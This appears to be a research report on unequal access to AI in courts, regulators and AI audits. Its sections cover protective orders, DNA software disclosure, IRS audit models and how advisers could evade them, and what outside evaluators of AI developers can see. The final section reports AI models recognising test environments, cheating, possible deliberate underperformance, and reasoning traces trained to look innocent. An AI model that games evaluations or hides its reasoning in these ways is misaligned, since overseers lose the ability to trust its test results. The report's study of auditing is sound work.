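Before handing sensitive documents to an opponent in a lawsuit, companies usually ask the judge for a protective order, which limits what the opponent may do with them. These orders now often deal with AI, and people without lawyers have done much worse on this issue.

Morgan kept his AI work private but had to name any AI tool he had used on V2X's confidential files. Dominguez Braswell also banned both sides from putting such files into an AI system unless the provider's contract met several conditions. The provider must not train on the material or keep it for that purpose, must not share it except as needed to run the service, and must delete it on request. The order acknowledged that this restriction rules out most, if not all, cheap or free tools and "disadvantages pro se litigants". Qualifying accounts may be available only to organisations,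 or may cost more than one person is likely to pay.

Morgan had complained that V2X's law firm had its own AI while the company was trying to restrict his. Dominguez Braswell asked in a footnote how people who can't afford better AI would keep up, but considered the risk of a leak too great to ignore. The order also warned both sides against marking too many documents confidential. In an employment case the company holds most of the documents, so each one it labels unnecessarily is another that the employee can't put into a chatbot.

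A stricter order applied in Warner's case. In October 2025 the court had forbidden anyone to upload documents marked confidential to any AI platform, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2026). Such a ban is harder on a plaintiff working alone, who has to read all of a few thousand pages, than on a company that can divide them among a team of lawyers.

A Kansas ruling of 2 December 2026 extended these limits to AI agents that work on a person's own computer. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark suit by Airbnb against Alan Tillman, who had no lawyer. The protective order required anyone submitting confidential material to an AI tool to certify certain safeguards in writing beforehand. Tillman kept Airbnb's files on his hard drive and let Codex, an AI agent linked to his ChatGPT account, work in that folder. He argued that he had uploaded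 nothing, but Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland held that giving Codex access amounted to submitting the files.

Wieland permanently barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay the company's costs of arguing the sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike the filings he had prepared with it. Tillman had a business-level account, but the order required him to certify that he could delete the files from the tool, and he said he couldn't vouch for what the provider kept in its backups. A large law firm can negotiate a contract in which the provider promises to delete files, which a single customer can rarely do.

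Business-grade tools should also strengthen a claim of privilege but don't guarantee it, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026). Under Rakoff's reasoning, a contract forbidding the provider from training on the user's data or disclosing it would answer the objection about confidentiality, but a lawyer would still have to direct the work because Claude is not a lawyer. Federal civil rules also give the opinions of lawyers and other representatives more protection than a party's own notes.

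Lawyers with business accounts therefore have an advantage, but in civil cases it comes more from which documents they can give to the software than from the secrecy of their own preparation. Their side's prompts don't always stay private either. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a federal judge recently held that the prompts an expert's team used to choose documents for her to read were part of the basis for her opinions, and that the opponent was entitled to them. The team had not kept a complete record of the prompts.

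### DNA software and face recognition

Requests to examine an opponent's AI system depend on a different argument from claims that a party's own notes are protected. A defendant who asks to examine the prosecution's software wants to test the evidence, and the company that owns the software is often not a party to the case.

The leading example is *State v. Pickett*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2021. Prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a commercial program that uses probabilistic genotyping to analyze mixed DNA samples. Corey Pickett's lawyers asked for its source code so that their experts could test the program before the judge decided whether a jury should hear the results. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court ordered access to the code and to records of the program's testing and known faults, under a protective order to keep this material from competitors.

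*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) explains why the court wasn't satisfied with the published research. Of the seven peer-reviewed studies that supported TrueAllele, its developer, Mark Perlin, had written six and had some professional involvement in the seventh. He also had a financial interest in the product. If a court cites a developer's studies to justify refusing an independent test, the defence cannot check whether the studies are right.

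Pickett's lawyers could also cite FST, another DNA program based on the same general method. Experts who read FST's code found that it left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA. This omission could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty, and nobody could have learned of it from the published description. The experts had the code only because a federal judge had ordered its disclosure in an earlier case. Pickett thus benefited from a request by a defendant he had no connection with, much as a repeat player benefits from its own past cases.

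A California appeals court had ruled the other way in 2015, in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, also about TrueAllele. It reasoned that the defence expert evidently understood the method from patents and articles, and so did not need the code. But many different programs can fit the same description of a method. Two teams following the same article could choose different thresholds or handle poor samples differently, and get different answers about the same person.

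*Chubbs* is much closer to the normal result. Cen and colleagues found that judges declined to order disclosure in 21 of the 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties fought over the source code. That count leaves out cases where the defence never asked for the code, and a defender with hundreds of clients and no budget for a software expert may never ask. Most defendants therefore don't get what the well-prepared defence in *Pickett* won. Where judges refused, nobody outside the company checked TrueAllele's code for the case, but its results may still have been right.

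A defendant's access to the software may matter even if prosecutors never show its result to a jury. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), also in New Jersey, police investigating an armed robbery had a security camera image of the robber. A New York police unit ran the image through face recognition software and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked Arteaga out of sets of photographs, and the prosecution built its case on those identifications.

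Arteaga's lawyers asked for the name, source code and error rates of the program the police had used. They also asked whether anyone had edited the image, who else had appeared on the list of possible matches, and how well trained the analyst was. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court ordered disclosure. It reasoned that the defence needed the information to challenge the investigation and the witnesses, and to argue that someone else did it. The court also said that without the information, nobody could tell whether the evidence would help the accused.

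Face recognition software looks for people who resemble the robber. If it picks the wrong person, it tends to pick someone a witness could honestly mistake for the robber, so the witness's confidence is weaker evidence than it seems. A list showing Arteaga as the ninth closest match would be useful to the defence, and his lawyers could not have produced it with any AI tool they could buy.

### Rules for machine evidence and AI-written police reports

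A general rule could spare each defendant from having to win this argument separately. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for public comment. The rule would apply the standard for expert testimony to machine output offered without an expert witness. The party offering the output would have to show that it rests on enough data and on reliable methods, properly applied to the case.

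Rule 707 is not in force. The comment period closed in February 2026, and Law360 reported that by November officials were close to shelving their effort to write court rules for AI. Adopting the rule would help less with the problems in New Jersey than its supporters hoped. It would bind only federal courts, and it would not apply if an expert presented the software's results, as often happens with DNA evidence, or if police used a match only as a lead. It would also require proof of reliability without giving the opponent a right to inspect anything, although a party that refused an inspection might find reliability harder to prove.

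State legislatures have done more about police reports. A 2025 Utah law requires any report written wholly or partly with generative AI to carry a disclosure, and the officer to certify having checked it. A California law in force since January 2026 also requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the final report, and to record who used the software and which recordings the draft was based on.

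California's rule about drafts is more useful to a defence lawyer than a notice that AI helped to write a report, because the lawyer can find answers in the draft, not just a reason to ask questions. If the software wrote that a suspect "reached towards his waist" and the officer left the phrase in, the lawyer can compare the draft with the video and ask the officer whose observation it was. Prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, have asked police to disclose such use of AI, but their request is guidance rather than a statute. Laws like California's also apply without a motion or an expert, so they help defendants whose lawyers would never have thought to ask.

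### Evidence that an AI developer holds

People who sue over an AI system usually need evidence that the company controls. According to Cen and colleagues, many of these cases end early because claimants can't show why they need access without seeing some of the evidence, and the company needn't provide it until they show that need. They call this the "privatization of proof" and identify seven things that the company has and the claimant usually lacks. All seven appear in the lawsuit that *The New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles to train language models.

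| Source of inequality | What it makes possible | In the suit against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Trying chosen inputs and studying the results | The newspaper prompted the model repeatedly to make it reproduce articles |
| Data | Checking what the model learned from | The newspaper needed to search the training data for its own work |
| Documentation | Learning why the developer made its choices | OpenAI at first refused information about the model on commercial grounds |
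| Logs | Seeing how the system behaves with real users | The parties fought over keeping and sharing users' chats |
| Expertise | Knowing what to ask for and how to test it | OpenAI knew its data far better than the newspaper's lawyers did |
| Compute | Running large searches and tests | OpenAI supplied two virtual machines (simulated computers) for the search |
| Infrastructure | Using software built for such analysis | The newspaper had to work inside a system that OpenAI had set up |

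The search of the training data shows that a right of access may achieve little without the last three items. Lawyers and experts for the newspaper had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and results saved on one of the virtual machines disappeared. The newspaper said that OpenAI's engineers had deleted them, and OpenAI blamed the way the newspaper had used the system. The news organisations then asked OpenAI to admit or deny individual uses of their work, which by OpenAI's count amounted to nearly 500 million requests.

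The parties eventually agreed that OpenAI would search its own data for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. This puts the work on the party best able to do it. But the search could miss an article that another site had paraphrased, and the newspapers have to trust OpenAI to run it properly.

The two sides also fought over chat logs, which could show how often ChatGPT gave real users copied text. The newspaper couldn't establish this through its own prompting. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep its logs, including chats that users had deleted, and OpenAI objected that this violated the users' privacy. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over tens of millions of logs and an executive's personal journal (Schliep, 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL*).

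Companies cite trade secrets, privacy and cost when they refuse access to their software. Trade secrets seem to be the weakest reason for refusing all access, because a judge can use a protective order to limit access to a few named experts and can punish them if they leak the material. The New Jersey court accepted that TrueAllele's code was valuable and protected it this way. Some risk remains, because an expert who has studied one company's code may later work for another. Refusal is also harder to justify in criminal cases, because a prosecutor who can't get a company's permission for the defence to test its software can rely on other evidence, but a defendant can't choose what the prosecution uses.

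Privacy deserves more weight, because the users whose chats are at stake have no lawyer representing them in the case. Removing names and limiting the sample helps, though people often put identifying details in their chats. Such orders can also affect people in other cases. In January 2026, a ruling in the OpenAI copyright litigation held that users lack substantial privacy interests in chats they voluntarily gave the company, which helped the claimants get evidence from it. Rakoff cited that ruling when he held that Heppner could not have expected confidentiality, which was one of his reasons for letting prosecutors read Heppner's preparations.

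A judge can avoid that trade by granting requests like the copyright plaintiffs', who wanted logs as evidence of how a product behaves, and refusing requests like the one in *Assini*, where the plaintiffs wanted to see how one opponent was preparing his case. Sometimes the content of a particular chat is itself the issue. In December 2026, in lawsuits by victims, their families and the province of British Columbia, a federal judge in California ordered the release of ChatGPT's conversations with the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had fought to keep them secret, according to *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026).

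The burden of disclosure can be a real objection or an excuse. Perlin has told courts that TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, which would take eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. Experts don't normally test software by reading every line at that speed, and those who examined FST found its problem without doing so. But answering 500 million separate requests would have been absurd. Cen and colleagues suggest that judges ask what the claimant needs to prove, then find the least harmful access that would prove it. For example, a company that won't release its code might provide detailed test results and supervised use of the system. This works only if the claimant has an expert who can judge whether the substitute is good enough.

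### Showing that a fairer model exists

Discrimination law sometimes requires the weaker party to prove something about a model that neither side has built. Under Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination, a rejected applicant can challenge a hiring system that produces different results for different groups, even if nobody intended it. The applicant must first show that difference. If the employer answers that the system serves a genuine business need, the applicant must then prove that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative that met the same need without undue hardship, or lose the case.

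If the hiring system is a large AI model, the obvious way to prove that a better one is possible is to train one, which few applicants could afford. They might also ask for the employer's model or training data, but the employer could say that both are trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes using small models to estimate what a large one could achieve.

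The method measures unfairness as the difference between the shares of each group that the model selects. If the model selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the gap is 15 percentage points. The method measures performance by cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of error. For each applicant, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 10% gives a loss of 2.30. The model's score is the average loss over all applicants, and lower is better.

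For a model of a given size, each level of unfairness has a lowest possible loss. Plotted on a graph, these points form a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model can become fairer without making more errors only if it lies above the curve, in which case a less discriminatory alternative exists. The applicant therefore needs to know where the curve lies, but doesn't have to produce any particular model on it.

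Finding the curve directly would mean training many large models, which costs even more than training one. Cen, Karthik and colleagues derived a formula for how the curve moves as models grow and train on more data. A claimant's expert can train as few as seven small models, each with a different balance between fairness and error, and use the results to fill in the formula's unknown numbers. The expert then enters the size of the employer's model and the amount of data it was trained on, and the formula estimates the curve for models that large.

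If the employer's model has a gap of 15 points and a loss of 0.50, and the estimated curve reaches the same loss at a gap of 8 points, the applicant could argue that an equally accurate model with about half the gap was possible. The formula gives an upper bound, so the best achievable loss should be no higher than the curve. The method is therefore better at showing that an alternative exists than at ruling one out. An employer whose model fell below the estimated curve couldn't use that to prove that no fairer model was available.

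The applicant doesn't need to see the employer's model, but the employer must supply the model's approximate size, the amount of training data and a small sample of that data. Both sides would normally already have the test data from earlier stages of the case. A judge worried about trade secrets should find this much easier to order than disclosure of the whole model, though a software company that isn't a party to the lawsuit may hold the information and resist providing it.

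Cen, Karthik and colleagues tested the formula in small experiments on synthetic data, and it still worked when some of their mathematical assumptions were violated. Real job applications are messier, and the formula covers only one measure of fairness and one of error. An employer could reply that its business need is something else, such as finding the best ten candidates out of a thousand, which average loss may measure poorly. It could also argue that building the fairer model would cost too much. The same curve can help estimate that cost, but the applicant would still need an expert to run the analysis and a judge willing to accept an estimate for a model that nobody has trained.

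## Regulators and the firms they oversee

A rejected job applicant may need a court order to see even a small sample of an employer's data. A regulator can usually demand a firm's records itself, and can often inspect the firm and fine it, but it has to oversee thousands of firms with a limited staff. AI could help the regulator choose which firms to examine, but it could also help firms' advisers avoid the regulator's attention.

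American tax collection has the fullest public record because two watchdogs inspect it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS had 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from ten on its first public list in 2022. The 2022 list was incomplete, and the IRS began 84 of the 126 uses after mid-2022, so the true growth was closer to threefold than twelvefold. Of the 126 uses, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of those were in operation.

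### How the IRS chooses partnerships to audit

A partnership pays no income tax. It passes its profits and losses to its partners, who report them on their own returns. Some partners are themselves partnerships, so an auditor may have to trace money through many layers to find out who owes tax. Between tax years 2011 and 2023, the number of returns from partnerships with at least $10 million in assets rose from 140,577 to 334,686, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026). The share the IRS audited fell from 2.7% (about 3,800 audits) to less than 0.1% (fewer than 340).

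In 2021 the IRS set up a programme that used machine learning to find the riskiest of the largest partnerships. Tax specialists identified the kinds of transaction that most often cause problems, and the model used them to assess each return. Staff then reviewed the model's selection and decided which returns to audit.

| Step, for tax year 2021 | Returns |
|---|---|
| The model analysed | 282,884 |
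| The model picked out for consideration | 1,617 |
| Staff shortlisted, across industries | 150 |
| Staff chose for audit, including related partnerships | 82 |
| The IRS had closed by December 2025 | 36 |
| Closed with no change to the return | 33 |

The 92% no-change rate is an early result and is biased upward. IRS managers told the inspector general that audits which find nothing tend to finish sooner, and 46 of the 82 cases were still open or waiting for an auditor. The final rate will almost certainly be lower, but it can't fall below 40%, because 33 of the 82 cases have already ended without a change. The rate for all partnership returns from 2021 was 47%. To match that, no more than five of the remaining 46 cases could end without a change.

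A no-change result also doesn't prove that the model's selection was poor. The partnership may have paid what it owed, or the auditors may have failed to follow the money through the partnership's layers. Even a high rate of no-change audits could be acceptable, because a study the IRS took part in found that each dollar spent on auditing complex partnerships brings in $20.

It is also unclear whether the IRS would have done worse without AI. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) reports that the agency had no adequate process for comparing its models with earlier methods once the models were in use. A pilot on individual tax returns did make this comparison, and showed that the new model would have produced more tax per hour of auditing but also more audits that found nothing. The IRS had not decided whether to adopt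 the model, a choice that might depend on whether it cares more about raising revenue or leaving honest taxpayers alone.

Neither watchdog examined what software the partnerships' advisers use, so the records show what the IRS can do but not whether it is ahead of or behind the firms.

### How advisers can avoid detection

Firms game a detection system by learning what it flags and changing their behaviour to avoid it, without complying any better. The IRS left a simple opening for this in its partnership programme because it ran its model only once and never applied it to 2,204 returns that arrived after February 2023. Most of these partnerships probably filed after the cut-off for ordinary reasons. A partnership whose financial year ends in June, for example, can file as late as the following March. TIGTA didn't report that any had filed then to avoid the model, but it warned that the cut-off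 gave large partnerships a way to avoid a layer of review. The IRS agreed to run the selection several times a year.

Advisers could also disguise what a return contains. The IRS models find patterns in current returns, such as the usual relationships between lines, without relying on the results of past audits. An adviser with data on similar firms could split a doubtful deduction among several lines or related partnerships until each return looked ordinary. Such a model may also miss a tax shelter that hundreds of firms have copied, because the shelter has become normal. TIGTA recommended feeding audit results back into the models, which would help with this problem if auditors had caught some of those firms.

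In a made-up example, a false deduction saves a partnership's owners $1 million in tax, and an audit would always find it and make them repay the tax plus a 20% penalty. If the model causes the IRS to audit 10% of such returns, the expected cost of cheating is $120,000. If an adviser disguises the return as an ordinary one and the chance of an audit falls to 0.1%, the expected cost is $1,200. Knowing how to avoid the model is then worth nearly $119,000 to one client.

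Random audits are the best response to this because disguising a return doesn't change its chance of being selected. If the IRS also audited 1% of all these returns at random, the expected cost of cheating would be at least $12,000, which is still too little to deter anyone who cared only about money. These random audits would number about 3,300 a year, roughly ten times the recent number of audits. The IRS had hoped to reach an overall audit rate of 1% for large partnerships by tax year 2026, but Congress cut the extra money it had promised the agency from $79.4 billion to about $26 billion.

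Large accounting firms deal with the IRS repeatedly, but audits are currently too rare for them to work out the model's rules by watching which of their clients are selected. At the current rate, an adviser with 1,000 large partnerships as clients would see at most about one audit a year, so it also has little reason to try.

In October 2023 the IRS sent letters to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained a discrepancy. Of these, 163 did not reply, and another 182 sent replies that the IRS rejected as inadequate. The IRS then decided to audit none of the 483, because it lacked staff and the three-year limit for auditing the returns was running out. Better detection would not have helped, because the IRS had already identified returns it thought it should examine. Advisers could see that partnerships that ignored the letter fared no worse than those that spent money answering it.

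The IRS can also make gaming harder by keeping its methods secret. In June 2025 it could withhold 65 of its 126 uses of AI from the public list because they were either sensitive or research. Secrecy also hurts honest taxpayers, who can contest an audit's result but can't easily find out why the IRS chose them. This matters more as the IRS uses AI for more than choosing whom to audit. In November 2026 an IRS official said the agency was piloting an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases, after other models had flagged and sorted the returns. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026) asks what records the IRS must keep so that a taxpayer can find out what the agent left out.

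Inspectors can partly make up for this secrecy because they can see what taxpayers can't, and they have found gaps in the IRS's own records. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracks data-quality checks for its high-impact models. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that by then the agency had hundreds of uses of AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

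### Staff, contracts and the duty to give reasons

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would help make up for cuts to the IRS workforce, as FedScoop reported. But the cuts also removed people who build and run the AI. The agency's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, and the team that checks whether projects follow the rules lost more than three quarters of its staff. Another team stopped supporting ten of the 11 AI projects it had been helping.

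A hiring freeze prevents the IRS from replacing these specialists, and even without the freeze, federal pay scales would make it hard to outbid private employers. The IRS has mainly lost experience. Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog’s FY27 priorities*, reports that total headcount is still in line with historical levels but many experienced employees left quickly.

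The agency still needs staff to manage the purchase when it buys AI from a company. About 80% of its uses of AI involved a contractor, and its procurement office lost more than 40% of its people between May and June 2025. New contracts also needed approval at the level of the Treasury Secretary. Officials had to justify the licence for a platform that supports several AI projects, and could get it for only six months at a time. The department's chief information officer prefers commercial products that have already passed a federal security review. These may be cheaper and quicker to obtain, but a tax adviser may be able to buy the same product and test returns against it.

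Staff losses can also make the models worse. Officials told GAO that fewer auditors will complete fewer audits, which leaves less data for training new models or updating old ones when tax law changes. A model that finds more suspicious returns also adds little if auditors already have more than they can examine. One official said the agency might never use a model that ranks returns for audit, because the programme might have nobody to carry out the audits.

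Regulators also have to explain their decisions in ways that firms don't. An American agency that makes a rule must consider relevant public comments and be ready to defend its reasons in court. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes concern that AI could make such decisions harder to explain. Former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). A company that opposes a rule can use AI to look for weaknesses in it without having to justify its method to anyone.

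Despite these handicaps, the IRS can compare all partnership returns and demand the records behind any one of them. No adviser can see all the returns. One capable auditor with these powers can learn things about a firm that no software could infer from public data. The law allows the IRS to examine far more partnerships than it does.

### Complaints about financial companies

In financial regulation, complaints offer a better public record than inspections do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) accepts complaints from the public and sends most of them to the companies concerned, which should normally reply within 15 days. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives the complaint totals.

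| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

In 2025, 88% of the complaints concerned credit reports. The bureau believes that language models and AI agents contributed to the surge, along with credit repair organisations, which charge people to remove bad entries from their reports, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). AI can't explain the whole trend, because complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* points to a viral TikTok scam that told people to claim money from a fictitious settlement with the payment service Zelle. The scam can explain only a small part of the surge, because the bureau received about 15,000 complaints about Zelle in two months, compared with the millions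 of complaints in the table.

The bureau kept up with the volume because it mostly forwards complaints to companies rather than investigating each one, which leaves the extra work to the companies. Of the complaints it forwarded, 97% went out within a day, and companies answered 99.6% on time. One credit reporting agency returned more than 90% of the roughly 469,800 complaints that companies sent back as suspected fraud, so the total may reflect how that agency screens its mail as much as how many complaints were fraudulent.

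Companies corrected something or gave other non-monetary relief in 40% of the credit reporting cases. Many of the people in these cases may have had a genuine error on file. It may also be cheaper for a company to delete an entry than to defend it, in which case a credit repair firm could use AI to get accurate debts removed. The totals don't show how often each happens. If accurate debts are often removed, lenders lose information they need, and the bureau finds it harder to spot the companies that mistreat people.

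### Filings that arrive faster than agencies can answer

Some agencies can't pass on the work of handling extra requests made with AI. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched for surges in such requests in 12 countries. From 2,288 candidate services, they kept 84 cases in which an official or another reputable source said AI had led to more requests or more complicated ones. Officials said so in 58 of the 84. Some German social courts, for example, attributed much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to claims written with AI. In almost all 84 cases, people seemed to be writing text with a chatbot and submitting it themselves, rather than leaving the whole task to an agent.

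This is good evidence that many officials think AI is adding to their work, but weaker evidence that they are right. An agency with a growing backlog may prefer to blame chatbots rather than its own management. Schmitz and colleagues plotted the volume of requests to 12 services and found that only some of the surges began around ChatGPT's release. In Britain, complaints services and freedom of information officers are also receiving more cases, but Rosenbaum acknowledges in *Generative complaints* that there is limited direct evidence that AI is the cause.

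AI-written comments on proposed rules are harder to process than the form letters of older mass campaigns. When thousands of people send the same letter, software can group the copies and an official can read one. AI can write a different letter for each person, and IRS lawyers say they must consider every unique comment, including those written by AI. A separate GAO report on tax regulations describes a 2023 proposal on digital assets that drew 44,821 comments, some from people who said they had used AI. The IRS had no way to identify AI-written comments and no policy for handling them.

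The IRS nevertheless finished that rule without much delay, and officials said they had enough staff at the time. The same volume might cause more trouble now, after the cuts of 2025. The reported size of a campaign can also be misleading. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could claim to speak for up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this and raised one count from 310 to more than a million. Newspapers had reported 500,000 comments on another proposal that had received about 164,000.

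AI-written text is also slowing government purchasing, which regulators depend on for their own AI tools. Agencies often ask companies what they could supply before buying something, and Wilkinson (2026) reports in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* that AI-generated replies have inundated them.

Shah and Levy found that more people now file without a lawyer, which should also mean more work for the agencies that people sue. The Vermont suits that asked a court to make the immigration agency act are an early example. The suits show that a surge in filings can reach an agency through the courts, but not whether it slowed the agency's decisions on other people's applications. The US Tax Court, where taxpayers challenge the IRS, is considering penalties for misusing AI, but is moving cautiously because so many of the people who appear there have no lawyer, according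 to the National Law Review's *IRS Roundup* (2026).

An agency can respond by discouraging requests or by handling more of them. Fees, limits on filing and in-person appointments are quick to introduce, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. A $20 fee would cost someone who files 10,000 requests $200,000, but it would also deter some people with one good request and little money. Schmitz and colleagues suggest checking filers' identities online, which would let an agency limit each person's requests without charging for them. Limiting the number of requests would do little about requests that are longer and more complicated. To handle those, an agency needs more staff, better software or a simpler form that leaves less room for generated text.

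### Measuring whether the gap changes enforcement

No regulator has published a measure of its enforcement before and after a change in how its access to AI compares with that of the firms it oversees. The nearest figure comes from CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*, which reports that IRS audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff. That fall mainly reflects the loss of staff, although AI did not prevent it. The figure also covers only one year, and a large audit can take several.

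The IRS could get a much better measure of whether filers are learning to avoid its model by comparing, each year, audits of returns the model chose with audits of returns chosen at random. If the model's audits found less unpaid tax over time while the random ones found as much as before, filers would probably have learned to avoid the model. If both found less, people would probably be paying more of what they owe. The agency already audits a representative sample of taxpayers for research. But in 2024 GAO found that the agency had not fully documented the AI models that help select that sample, according to FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models*. Without full documentation, it is hard to tell whether a change in the results comes from taxpayers' behaviour or from the way the IRS chose the sample.

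## What auditors of AI developers are allowed to see and use

An external auditor of an AI developer usually has to ask for access, and the developer can refuse. The IRS, by contrast, can legally demand a partnership's records, though it rarely has the staff to read them. The developer also makes some of the best tools an auditor could use, and works with its newest models before anyone outside can buy them. The auditor can therefore lack access to both the system and the tools for examining it, and the developer controls much of that access.

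AI developers and their auditors are the most unequal opponents in this report. A prosecutor and a public defender may have unequal budgets, but both buy AI from other companies, whereas a developer makes the AI that its auditor examines. A defendant who can't see the source code of a DNA program can ask a judge to order its release, as Corey Pickett did. But if a developer refuses an auditor's request, the auditor can usually only turn down the job or publish a less certain report.

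### From queries to model weights

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms for describing an auditor's access. Black-box access lets the auditor send a model requests and study its answers. White-box access extends to the model itself, including its weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute every answer. Grey-box access falls between the two. The paper also introduced the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how the company built, tested and deployed the model.

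| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers | That a particular failure occurs |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Whether a harmful answer was nearly as likely as the safe one |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on new examples | Whether safety training removed a harmful ability or only hid it |
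| White-box | Examine the weights and internal calculations | Why a failure occurs, and whether a type of failure is unlikely |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | Whether a fault came from the data or from a decision by the company |

Fine-tuning is normally part of white-box access, but a company can offer it through an online interface without sharing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.5.

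A black-box test can prove that a model has a fault, because one bad answer is enough, but it can't prove that the model has none. Suppose an auditor sends n randomly chosen requests and gets no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 3,000 safe answers, the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%. A model that receives ten million requests a day could still give up to 10,000 dangerous answers daily. People who want to misuse a model don't choose their requests at random, so they may succeed much more often.

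An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, and use this to search for the model's worst behaviour. For models that process images, this works much better than searching without the weights. The advantage is less clear for language models because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, are competitive there. They still recommend using both kinds of method because each finds failures that the other tends to miss.

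White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor checking whether a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics can send requests and collect many examples in which it doesn't. White-box access also lets the auditor test whether another program can infer the user's politics from the chatbot's internal calculations. If the program can't, the chatbot is less likely to be using that information. But the program may have been too weak to find it, and methods for interpreting models' internal workings remain imperfect.

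Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying ability may remain. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning a model, or training it further, on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid its safety training. An auditor who can only send requests mostly learns how well the refusals work. With permission to fine-tune the model, the auditor can learn what a thief might do with stolen weights.

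Auditors can learn things from a company's documents that no test of the model would reveal. Internal test results show whether the company knew about a fault before release and what it did about it. They also show which risks the company has already examined, so the auditor can spend time on others. Access to the company's code and settings also saves work, because getting the settings for fine-tuning right can take weeks or months, and an auditor without them has to repeat that work.

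*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a good case that an audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the system. This access provides evidence about the specific system under review, carries less risk than deeper access, and should produce results that are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. The last of these advantages is weaker now. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the test environment. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

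Auditors can look for this problem in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before answering. The 2024 categories did not include the chain of thought, and companies often show customers only a summary of it. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning. The review uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

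The chain of thought is useful to an auditor only if the company hasn't trained the model to make it look innocent, and the auditor can't easily tell from the text whether it has. METR therefore also needed information about how OpenAI trained and tested GPT-5, and got some of it from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". METR had to trust any answers it couldn't check against other evidence.

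### What outside evaluators received

As of January 2026, most outside assessments still used public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). When an assessment did involve private information, the developer could strongly influence its timing, scope and publication. METR had better access in 2026 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports, and studied the most capable internal models at four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

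| Subject and date | What METR received | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March 2026 | Each company's most capable models, raw chains of thought, and information about internal use and monitoring | Which of its private information METR could publish, and whether it stayed in the exercise |
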